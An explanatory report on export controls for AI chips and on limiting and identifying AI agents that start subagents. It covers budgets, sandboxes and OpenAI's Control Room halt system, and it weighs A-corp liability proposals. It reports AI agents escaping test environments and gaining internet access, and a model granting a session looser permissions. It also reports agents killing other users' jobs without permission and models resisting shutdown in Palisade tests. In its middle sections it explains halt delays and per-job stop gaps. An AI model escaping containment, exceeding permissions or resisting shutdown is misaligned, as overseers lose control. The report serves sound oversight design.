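The performance limits remain, but a limit enforced through licences is only as strict as the officials who grant the licences. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the threshold, yet the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell it to China. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

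The licences came with a quota for each buyer. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, understands it to be up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The full quota amounts to about 1.58 billion TPP, so a single Chinese company could get as much computing power as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a friendly middle-sized country over three years with its cap doubled.

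In July 2026, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, Beijing allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. Sales then picked up. In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200 (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, a Bloomberg report). In November, the company said it had stopped shipping them.

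At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips, less than one company's reported allowance, so the American quota probably did not limit sales. Technopolis News reports that China had been refusing most H200 deliveries. Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told the publication that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

### Renting chips abroad

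A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in Malaysia and sending its data there. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't subject to its export rules, because the chip stayed in place and nothing was exported.

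That made sense for a rule about shipping goods, but the chip limits are meant to restrict what Chinese developers can compute. Representative Michael Lawler, whose bill to extend export controls to remote access has passed the House, told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, but it doesn't describe the signs. An export lawyer it quotes thinks the training may have taken place in data centres outside China.

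BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres that serve companies with Chinese parents narrows this gap. It applies if the supplier knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to customers from China, the other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

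Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. If the threshold covers all such customers together, as its wording suggests, a Chinese developer gains nothing by renting the same data centre through five subsidiaries. It might gain by renting from different data centres, since ten unrelated operators could each provide 700 H100s, or 7,000 in total, and stay below the threshold. Training one model on all 7,000 would require constant traffic between the sites, which could make them count as linked. But a company can run a finished model for its users at ten separate sites almost as well as at one.

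The rule also applies to chips after they are sold. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later gives Chinese companies access above the threshold, the change of use can require a licence, even if the current holder took no part in the original purchase. Data centres that already gave Chinese companies such access have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

All this depends on knowing who the customers are. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, overseas data centres that serve companies from the restricted countries must identify their end users. A chip performs the same calculations for a Singaporean start-up as for a Singaporean front company with a parent in Shenzhen, so a hardware limit relies on the same ownership research as the Entity List.

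BIS added a cruder safeguard by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers diversion likely. The requirement applies to a Malaysian hospital as well as to a smuggler, but buyers with a US parent, such as a US cloud company operating in Malaysia, can qualify for an exemption.

The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the new rules could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expects a backlog of orders for newer chips to make up for the lost revenue. If she is right, most of the harm will fall on data centres in Southeast Asia that lose either their supplier or their Chinese customers. Some of them may turn to other chipmakers, whose hardware US officials would find harder to control.

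### Checking where a chip is

A licence for Malaysia also assumes that the chip stays in Malaysia. US authorities suspect the Singapore-based company Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, but American agents and Singaporean police did not inspect the company's sites until June 2025, when Nvidia also put it on a "no sell" list. Singapore has also looked into possible false declarations about servers sent on to Malaysia. For much of that time, the authorities had little besides the company's paperwork to establish where the chips were.

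Supporters of location verification want evidence from the chip itself. In the simplest method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The server measures the delay. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

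A smuggler can make the answer slower but not faster, so they can't make a distant chip look close. A bad connection can make a nearby chip look distant, but the server can try several times and use the quickest answer. The weak point is the secret key, because someone who extracts the keys from a thousand chips and copies them to one machine in Singapore can use that machine to answer for all of them while the chips run in China. This is the Sybil attack again, with chips as the identities. How useful the method is depends on how much it costs to extract a key from a chip.

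The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some way of checking whether exported chips have been diverted, but not necessarily this method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as options. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger without legal training points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to choose among them. That version also refers to "periodic" inspections, which needn't be unannounced, and an owner who knows the date can arrange for the right chips to be in the building. An attestation is weaker still, since it relies on the suspected smuggler's own word.

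Manufacturers have resisted. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. Nvidia didn't comment, and Foster has nothing in writing. His account is plausible because Nvidia announced software in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. It's unclear whether the software would still work if a customer tried to defeat it.

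The industry's commercial objection is stronger than its technical one. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years against giving up the Chinese market, and called doing so "a disservice to our country". Buyers abroad may also hesitate to buy a chip that a foreign government can monitor or control. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors and argued that a remote off switch would create a weakness that hackers could exploit.

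China had its own reasons to discourage purchases from Nvidia, so the complaint partly served its interests. But a government that depends on foreign chips for its banks or army has grounds to worry about any channel it doesn't control, and American officials would say the same about Chinese chips that sent information to Beijing.

The risk depends on what the channel can do. A check that establishes only that a chip is near Singapore needn't reveal what the chip is calculating, or even which building it is in. Whoever runs the servers does learn when the chip is online, and a combined record of all advanced chips would be valuable to spies, which is a reason to keep the locations coarse and delete them quickly. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, verified before the chip can connect. That would give the United States control over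 chips already sold, but a software fault, a stolen signing key or a diplomatic quarrel could then shut down data centres in friendly countries. The coarse location check seems justified if the keys prove hard to extract, but the operating licence would need a much stronger justification than smuggling alone.

A location check would mainly help against physical smuggling, where it could spare honest importers some inspections and make an export licence for Malaysia easier to grant. Even a perfect check would miss most older chips and all Chinese-made ones, and it would have no effect on a data centre that legally keeps its chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese customer that hides its identity.

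In early December 2026, Congress was still negotiating over whether to include the Chip Security Act and related measures in the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the package on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

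## Sandbox limits on agents that can start other agents

An AI agent can get a second identity far more cheaply than a chip buyer can register a company, by starting another agent. A coding agent repairing a large program may start ten subagents, give each a part of the program, and collect the results. Each subagent is usually the same model with new instructions, so it takes seconds to start and may cost only a few cents. If a limit applies to each agent separately, the job has eleven allowances instead of one.

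To contain any damage, developers usually run agents in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts which files a program can open, which machines it can contact, and how much memory and processing time it can use. Sandboxes are older than AI agents, and operating system designers have long had to deal with ordinary programs that start other programs.

### Limits on a process and on a group

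On Linux, the operating system of most servers, a running program is called a process, and it can start another process by forking, or copying itself. An administrator can cap the memory of each process. The copy inherits the cap, but its memory use is counted separately. With a cap of 1 GB, a program that forks into 50 processes can use 50 GB, so a server with 32 GB could run out of memory while every process was still within its limit.

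Linux can also limit a whole group of processes. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's documentation of this feature, explains that every process belongs to exactly one group and that a new process starts in its parent's group. Groups can contain other groups, and a group's memory count includes everything in the groups inside it. If the administrator caps the group at 4 GB, the same 50 processes must share that amount, an average of 80 MB each, and forking more processes doesn't raise the cap.

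| Processes | Most memory at 1 GB per process | Most memory at 4 GB per group | With both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 GB | 4 GB | 1 GB |
| 4 | 4 GB | 4 GB | 4 GB |
| 50 | 50 GB | 4 GB | 4 GB |
| 500 | 500 GB | 4 GB | 4 GB |

It often makes sense to limit memory both for each process and for the whole group. With only the group cap, one faulty process can take nearly all of the 4 GB and leave too little for the other 49. With both limits, it can take at most a quarter. The limit on each process helps share memory fairly, much like a rate limit on an AI service, but only the group cap bounds the total.

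A program may also divide its group into subgroups with their own limits. Heo notes that these limits can add up to more than the parent group has. Ten subgroups with limits of 1 GB each can sit under a 4 GB parent, because no setting further down can override the parent's limit. Leaving the group is also difficult, because a user who controls two separate groups can't move a process from one to the other without permission over the group that contains both.

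An administrator can kill every process in a group and its subgroups with one command, even if some of them are forking at that moment. An administrator who killed them one at a time might never finish if the program started new processes faster than the administrator could find them.

Heo calls the memory count "not completely water-tight", though it tracks all major uses. A bigger gap for AI agents is that a group covers only one machine. If an agent rents a cloud server or asks another company's agent for help, its own machine doesn't count the work done elsewhere.

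### Copied and divided budgets

An operator can give an agent a budget of money, tokens, or actions such as running a command or sending a message. When an agent with $100 starts a subagent, the software that runs them can either copy the budget, so the subagent gets its own $100, or divide it, so whatever the subagent gets comes out of the parent's budget.

An operator can easily copy the budget by mistake. If they write it as a setting, such as a maximum cost per agent, every new agent may load the same setting. The table below shows what happens if each agent starts three subagents, each of those starts three more, and so on.

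| Generations of subagents | Agents | Total budget if copied | Total budget if divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | 4 | $400 | $100 |
| 2 | 13 | $1,300 | $100 |
| 3 | 40 | $4,000 | $100 |
| 4 | 121 | $12,100 | $100 |

With a budget *B*, *k* subagents per agent and *d* generations, copying allows a total of

*B*(1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*^*d*)

Under division, a first agent with $100 might keep $40 and give $20 to each of three subagents. Each of those might keep $5 and give $5 to each of three more. All the balances still add up to $100. The total is preserved in the same way for any starting budget *B*, however the agents divide it. Let *S* be the total spent so far and *R* the sum of the remaining balances. Starting a subagent moves money between balances, which leaves *R* unchanged. Spending a dollar lowers *R* by one and raises *S* by one. So *S* + *R* always equals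 *B*, and since no balance can fall below zero, *S* can never exceed *B*.

As with extra accounts, the cost of getting around a per-agent limit, per unit of extra allowance, is the cost of a new identity divided by the allowance it brings. If a subagent costs 2 cents to start and gets a copy of its parent's $100 budget, that adds only 0.02 percent to each dollar spent. If the parent's budget is divided among its subagents instead, a new subagent brings no extra allowance, so the operator doesn't need to worry about how cheap it is to start.

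An operator could instead give each new agent its own copy of the budget and cap the number of agents. Forty agents with $100 each can spend at most $4,000. But the cap must count all descendants of the first agent, because a limit of three subagents per agent produced the table above. The operator therefore still needs one limit for all the agents together, and may as well set it in dollars.

Something other than the agents has to keep the balances and set money aside before an action starts. Otherwise ten subagents could check a shared balance at the same moment, each find $10 left, and spend $100 in total. A subagent that finishes early can return what it hasn't used, but only once.

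A parent that divides its budget among subagents must guess what each will need. A subagent given $20 may run out just before finishing a $22 task, while another returns $15 unused. A shared pool avoids this by letting all the subagents draw on the same $100, as the Linux processes draw on the same 4 GB. The total is still fixed, but one subagent stuck in a loop can drain the pool before the others have started.

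A limit of zero can be copied to every subagent without raising the total allowed. If an agent may not send any email, an operator can give the same rule to 40 subagents, and they will still send none as long as they obey it. If the rule instead allows one email per agent, the 40 subagents can send 40 emails in total.

### Permission by identity and permission by capability

A budget limits how much an agent does, but an operator also has to decide what the agent may do. Most computer systems decide this by identity. They check which person or program is asking and look up its permissions in a list.

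*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this can go wrong with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to its own system directory, where it kept statistics, and it let customers name a file for optional debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the operating system allowed the write because the request came from the compiler, which did have permission. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

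The compiler was a deputy, acting on the customer's behalf with its own authority. It was confused in that it used its own permission to access a file the customer had chosen. The list of permissions was correct for both of them, but the operating system could not determine which of them had chosen the file.

Capability security avoids this by making permission something a program holds. A capability is an unforgeable permission to do a particular thing to a particular object, and the system doesn't need to check who presents it. The University of Washington's lecture notes on sandboxing, *capsicum*, show how this would fix the compiler. The customer would open the file and give the compiler the open connection instead of the file's name. Since the customer can't open the billing file for writing, they couldn't give the compiler a connection that lets it write there. The compiler could instead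 check every name against the customer's own permissions, but the file a name refers to may change between the check and the use.

An AI agent can easily become a confused deputy. If it reads its owner's email and can also send the owner's files, a stranger may get a file by writing an email that the agent mistakes for an instruction. An agent that only has to summarise the inbox could hold only a capability to read it. It might still make the same mistake, but it couldn't send the file.

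The two approaches also differ in how they handle new agents. A new subagent isn't on any list of permissions, so somebody has to add it. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues point out in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that agents may exist for only a few seconds. The easy workaround is to let the subagent log in as its owner. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation, because nobody can tell from the log which of the two acted, and the owner can't revoke the subagent's access without changing their own password. The subagent can also do everything the owner is allowed to do.

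Under a capability system, a new agent starts with no permissions and receives only those its parent passes on. A parent that can read and change a file might give a subagent permission only to read it. Even a thousand subagents therefore can't reach anything the first agent couldn't. Bucci and colleagues want each transfer of permission to be recorded and separately revocable. Suppose Alice gives a permission to Bob, who passes it to Carol, who passes it to Dave. If Dave misuses it, Alice can hold Bob responsible without knowing who Dave is, and Bob can trace the misuse further down the chain.

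Bucci and colleagues argue that forbidding agents to pass on their permissions usually backfires. An agent that can't pass on a permission can still share its password or make requests on the other agent's behalf, and either way the record shows the wrong agent.

Subagents can also accidentally end up with more access than they need. In one case that OpenAI judged low severity, a model started a second agent session with looser permissions than its task required. In a strict capability system, the parent could only have given the second session permissions that the parent itself held.

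A capability doesn't automatically limit total amounts. If ten subagents hold copies of a permission to pay a supplier up to $500, and the system counts each holder separately, they can pay $5,000. But if all the copies refer to one account with $500 in it, they can pay only $500 in total. To limit the total, the system has to apply the limit to the account rather than to each holder.

It is also hard to know which capabilities to grant an agent, because it works out its steps as it goes along, while ordinary software follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. The agent could ask its owner for each new permission, but after a few dozen requests the owner may click "OK" without reading them, or grant broad access to avoid being asked again. Identity also still matters once something has gone wrong, because somebody has to answer for the damage, and stopping one agent doesn't prevent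 its operator from starting the same one again. Registries of agents are meant to address this.

### Limits at the boundary

An operator can also limit what crosses the sandbox boundary instead of restricting individual agents. These limits apply to the agents' combined effects, so the agents can't get around them by starting more agents. If the sandbox has no network connection, none of the agents in it can send data over the internet. A payment provider can refuse any payment that would bring the total above $100, without knowing which agent is paying. A central halt can stop all the agents at once.

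OpenAI began to rely more on such limits in 2026, after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors detected that a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out its safeguards from training to release.

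OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access, inside isolated environments with further network barriers around them. It tests the barriers by having teams of its own models try to get out. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work without waiting for anyone to decide whether the alarm is serious.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that carries out the halt as connected to every research job that uses a model's output. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps. A monitor sends Control Room the ID of the job it wants to stop. When that job next requests output from a model, the model's servers check whether the job still has permission and refuse the request if it doesn't. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the servers keep a temporary copy of earlier permissions.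 OpenAI says it is working towards an immediate stop.

The point where agents get a model's output is a good place to put a halt, because a new subagent needs that output as much as its parent does and so can't avoid the check. But each stop order applies to a particular job. If subagents run under their parent's job ID, one order stops them all, just as one command can stop every process in a Linux group. If an agent could start a separate job with its own ID, somebody would have to find and stop that job too.

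Control Room also refuses all requests if it breaks down or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, so an agent can't keep running by disabling it. But a software fault in this one system can halt all of OpenAI's frontier research.

OpenAI doesn't claim that its sandboxes are impossible to breach, and with good reason. EconoTimes also reports that California sued the company in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards also change as a model nears release. Once a model has passed a safety review, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems, and OpenAI then relies more on monitoring the model than on containing it.

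### Delay and lost usefulness

A halt can't prevent harm that occurs before it takes effect. If that takes 35 seconds, an agent that acts once every five seconds can take seven more actions, and a group of 50 such agents can take 350. Refusing further output from the model also doesn't recall a message that an agent has already sent, and it may not stop a program that the agent has already started.

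Noticing the problem may take much longer than stopping it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the procedures OpenAI announced in August say monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they must pause the work. In that hour, the same 50 agents could take 36,000 actions. The automatic pause removes the wait when a model reaches the internet, but a person may still need to judge other kinds of misconduct.

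A cap on the total data leaving the sandbox can limit the loss until someone stops the agents. If the total is capped at 10 MB per hour, 50 agents can send only 10 MB in an hour, whereas an hourly cap of 10 MB per agent would let them send 500 MB. But 10 MB of text is well over a million words, and a list of passwords would take up a tiny fraction of it. The number of bytes is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how much damage they can do. A cap low enough to protect passwords would also stop most legitimate work.

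OpenAI's safeguards have required extra computation and delayed work. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives the figure for the extra computation. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, many jobs stayed paused until the company had moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment research. A model without live internet access also can't look up current documentation or download missing software, so its developers have to put copies inside the sandbox beforehand and will sometimes forget one.

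These drawbacks seem reasonable for a company training a model that might attack other systems. A small firm whose agent sorts invoices would probably benefit more from a low spending cap and narrow permissions, which have only minor drawbacks.

### When every agent does its part

Boundary limits also do not stop harm that passes through a permitted channel. A team of coding agents may have no internet access and a fixed budget, but somebody will eventually take its code out of the sandbox and use it. Limits on data and money do not detect whether that code is dangerous.

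In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents makes such code more dangerous than one agent does. In their main experiments, they gave the same programming task either to a single agent or to a team of one manager and eight coders. The manager split the task into eight parts, and the coders couldn't talk to each other. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the experiments covered five versions of Claude.

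In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and every missed case was fatal.

Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose which one to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even with no mistakes, this cost $1,445 per patient. Keeping to $1,000 meant treating at most 14 people and missing at least half of the sepsis cases.

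Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught on average about 16 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did, a difference of 59 percentage points. The difference was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues think the main cause is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have seen in groups of bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. They had another model read the agents' records, and it found that teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all the models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than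 a team's. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points.

That is fairly strong evidence, though the model that read the records also had the outcome of each run. Srinivasan and colleagues told it to quote evidence for every judgement, which should help, but the outcomes could still have influenced what it looked for. The explanation also worked less well in a second task, where the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A company therefore can't assume that a model whose teams behave well on one task will do so on another.

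A single agent given the same two goals usually put the patients first, so the teams' behavior can't be excused just because the cost limit was also an instruction. Each coder in the team mostly kept to the part it was assigned to write, which is usually what a developer wants from an agent, so the coders weren't careless or disobedient. The teams went wrong because nobody's part included checking whether patients would die.

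Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat sometimes helped. The best results came from making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. It also worked for news recommendations with every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind a single agent. The researchers found a similar gap, and a similar remedy, when teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals. They tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

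The safety lead needed more access than the other coders, which is in tension with the usual advice to give each agent as little access as possible. A simpler precaution would be to test the finished program on patients whose diagnosis is already known, and refuse to release it if it misses too many diagnoses. That limit applies to the effect itself, so it works equally well whether the team has nine members or nine hundred.

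### A fixed total in a crowd

A shared budget keeps the total fixed, but the agents may still waste it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and share a scarce resource. It compared a team, in which each person has their own agent and the agents can message each other, with a single coordinator that serves everyone. It used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

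In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight token budget that is too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million and usage is capped at 400,000 a minute. If the agents start every job at once, they can use up the budget in about four hours and leave many jobs unfinished. The agents should instead run only the most valuable jobs. The table shows the share of the best possible result that two Claude models achieved in three of the settings.

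| Setting | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared token budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merging code before a deadline | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Booking urgent clinic patients | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

Without messages, the teams sharing a token budget reached only 7 percent with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5. Even with messages, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of 4 to 10 percent in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall. A cap on total tokens can't prevent this interference, because one agent can take another's share without raising the total.

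In the fourth setting, personal assistants shared a food order or a booking, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases the message wasn't yet in the text it was working from. Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed cases, blocking the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 percent of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46 percent without the block.

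*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives an even simpler example of how a group can differ from its members. Nine agents choose between two services, A and B, or wait. The group completes all eight available jobs if at least six agents choose A and at least two choose B. If each agent independently chooses A about three-quarters of the time, the group completes 7.4 jobs on average. If all nine instead choose together, still picking A three-quarters of the time, they complete six jobs when they pick A and two when they pick B, for an average of five. Each agent chooses A equally often in both cases, so somebody watching one agent at a time would see no difference.

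The experiment found such an effect in two of the models, OpenAI's Sol and Google's Gemini. Groups did better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one, although the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both cases. Subagents are especially likely to have this problem because they are often copies of one model with similar instructions.

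Paliskara and colleagues could often fix their teams. For the token budget, they added a lead agent and told it to put the most valuable jobs first. The teams of four and eight then did better than a coordinator, but the largest teams didn't. At the clinic, giving every agent better instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent without a lead agent. But making one agent responsible for placing the food order worked no better than trying again.

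These remedies depend on somebody being in charge of the whole group. A company can appoint a lead for its own subagents, and a clinic can set rules for everyone who uses its calendar. When the agents belong to strangers who use the same service, usually only the service's operator can appoint a lead or set rules.

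## Registering AI agents and making someone liable

An operator whose service attracts strangers' agents can set fair rules for them only if it can tell whose agents they are. At the moment it usually can't, which makes limits that count identities less effective. A second account is easy to get because the company that issues it asks for little. A government can make a second identity hard to get by checking faces, since each person has only one.

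In the first example of a rate limit, an account cost $5 and came with 1,000 requests, so splitting requests across accounts added half a cent to the price of each one. Suppose the service instead gives 1,000 requests to each verified person, and a stranger charges $200 to take a face scan on someone else's behalf. Splitting now adds 20 cents per request, forty times as much. The operator doesn't have to guess which accounts are controlled by the same person, and honest customers keep their full allowance.

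Traceable identities also matter after something has gone wrong. A sandbox can contain some damage, but it doesn't compensate anyone harmed outside it. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, point out that the victim of an anonymous agent has nobody to sue, even with a complete record of what the agent did.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 percent run them on shared access keys, so their logs can't show which agent acted.

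### One agent or eighteen

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. A user lets Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT model and sends out a group of small Qwen agents, which use an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI comes to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's Wi-Fi. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the Claude agent that approved the connection.

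It's hard to say how many agents there were. Counting models gives one Claude, while counting running copies gives eighteen. Counting by goals might group some of the Claude and GPT agents together and leave out a Claude that took its instructions from the mapping service. An agent can also get a new model, new instructions and a new memory, one after another, until nothing of the original remains. Inspecting the agents wouldn't settle the count, because researchers can't reliably read an agent's goals from its weights.

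Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties an agent's action to the human or company behind it, as a bank's customer checks do for a payment. That link is enough to sue a user who told an agent to break into a network, or who was careless about what it might do. Thick identity distinguishes agents from one another by picking out a group of AI processes that pursue a stable and coherent set of goals, so that a penalty reaches the group whose behaviour it should change. They use "goal" to mean only a result that an agent's behaviour tends to bring about, so the agent needn't be conscious.

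They think thin identity is not enough because owners can't watch everything their agents do. If an employee of a supermarket chain attacks someone, the law can punish the employee as well as, or instead of, the employer, since the employee was best placed to prevent the attack.

Arbel and colleagues use the example of twins, Anna and Betty, to show how punishing the wrong agent can fail. Whenever Betty misbehaves, the court punishes Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to stop. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna can confess to everything while Betty continues to misbehave, so the court has to punish both. Copies of a model could behave like the twins in either case. In shutdown tests by Palisade Research, models that already resisted being switched off did so more often when told that no other copy existed. That suggests the existence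 of copies makes some difference to these models, but it doesn't establish whether the copies count as one agent or several.

### Algorithmic corporations

Arbel and colleagues would make that question less important by creating a legal form called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners must identify themselves when they set it up, and it can act only by signing with a secret digital key.

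The agent that holds the main key can pass narrower permissions to other agents, as in a capability system. A bank or shop checks the signature against a public registry in a fraction of a second, as a browser checks a website's certificate. Anything signed with a valid permission counts as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp can't blame a rogue subagent. This provides thin identity, because the signature can be traced to the A-corp and, through it, to its owners.

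Thick identity should then follow from ownership. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp holds both. If the A-corp causes harm, a court can take them away. The agent with the main key therefore has a reason to give wide powers only to agents that share its goals. For example, a Claude agent told to book a flight to Istanbul wouldn't let a Claude agent told to book one to Copenhagen spend the travel budget, but might let it compare taxi prices. An A-corp that chooses its agents badly runs out of money and disappears, so the A-corps that survive should be those whose agents work towards the same goals, and no outsider has to count the agents inside them.

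This gives a good reason not to share a valuable key with a stranger. But it doesn't prevent the opposite problem, splitting, because a key holder can guard the first key carefully and still get a second. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues say they expect registration costs, capital costs and the inconvenience of running extra A-corps to discourage this, and they observe that AT&T hasn't spun off millions of subsidiaries. The inconvenience might be much smaller for an AI-run business, though, since software can keep the books of a hundred companies about as easily as those of one. The fees and the capital requirement would then have to be the deterrent, and Arbel and colleagues don't say how high either should be.

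The assets also deter harm only up to their value. Suppose an A-corp owns $10,000 and has a 50 percent chance of losing all of it if its agents commit a fraud. The expected loss is $5,000, so a fraud that brings in $8,000 is still worthwhile. And the agents can spend the money before the victim gets to court. Courts can reverse some transfers made to escape creditors, but they can't recover computing time the agents have already used.

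The argument is also weaker for an A-corp without a long-running business and a reputation. An agent that has to finish a task by Friday loses little if a court seizes its A-corp's assets next year. Competition between A-corps doesn't solve this, because it removes those that waste money, but one that quietly harms people who never sue may do very well.

Arbel and colleagues don't expect people to adopt the A-corp form voluntarily in every case where it matters. A pedestrian can't choose which company's vehicle hits them, and a seller of illegal goods would rather not know who is buying. They would eventually require agents that take significant actions in public to act through an A-corp, and require businesses to check that the agents do. A business that didn't check could share the liability.

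### Whether a new agent brings a new allowance

China has built a national system that focuses on thin identity. He et al. work for the company and state bodies behind the system, which they planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. The lead author has a commercial stake, but they are frank about the system's weaknesses.

The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's face once, then gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number in place of the person's name. The center issues a credential for each agent the person registers, without another face scan. A service that checks the credential can confirm that a verified person is behind the agent, but not who that person is. To trace the agent, a legal authority must get the reference number from the center and then the name from the ministry. Registration was voluntary when He and colleagues wrote,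 though services can require it.

Services can't see when two agents have the same owner, so the system doesn't help them enforce a rate limit on each owner. A shop, for example, couldn't use it to stop somebody from buying 500 concert tickets through 100 agents. If a service bans one agent, the agent's owner can register another and start again. The center can cut off all of a person's agents at once, because it sees their common reference number, but its procedures allow this only after a formal request from an authorised government agency.

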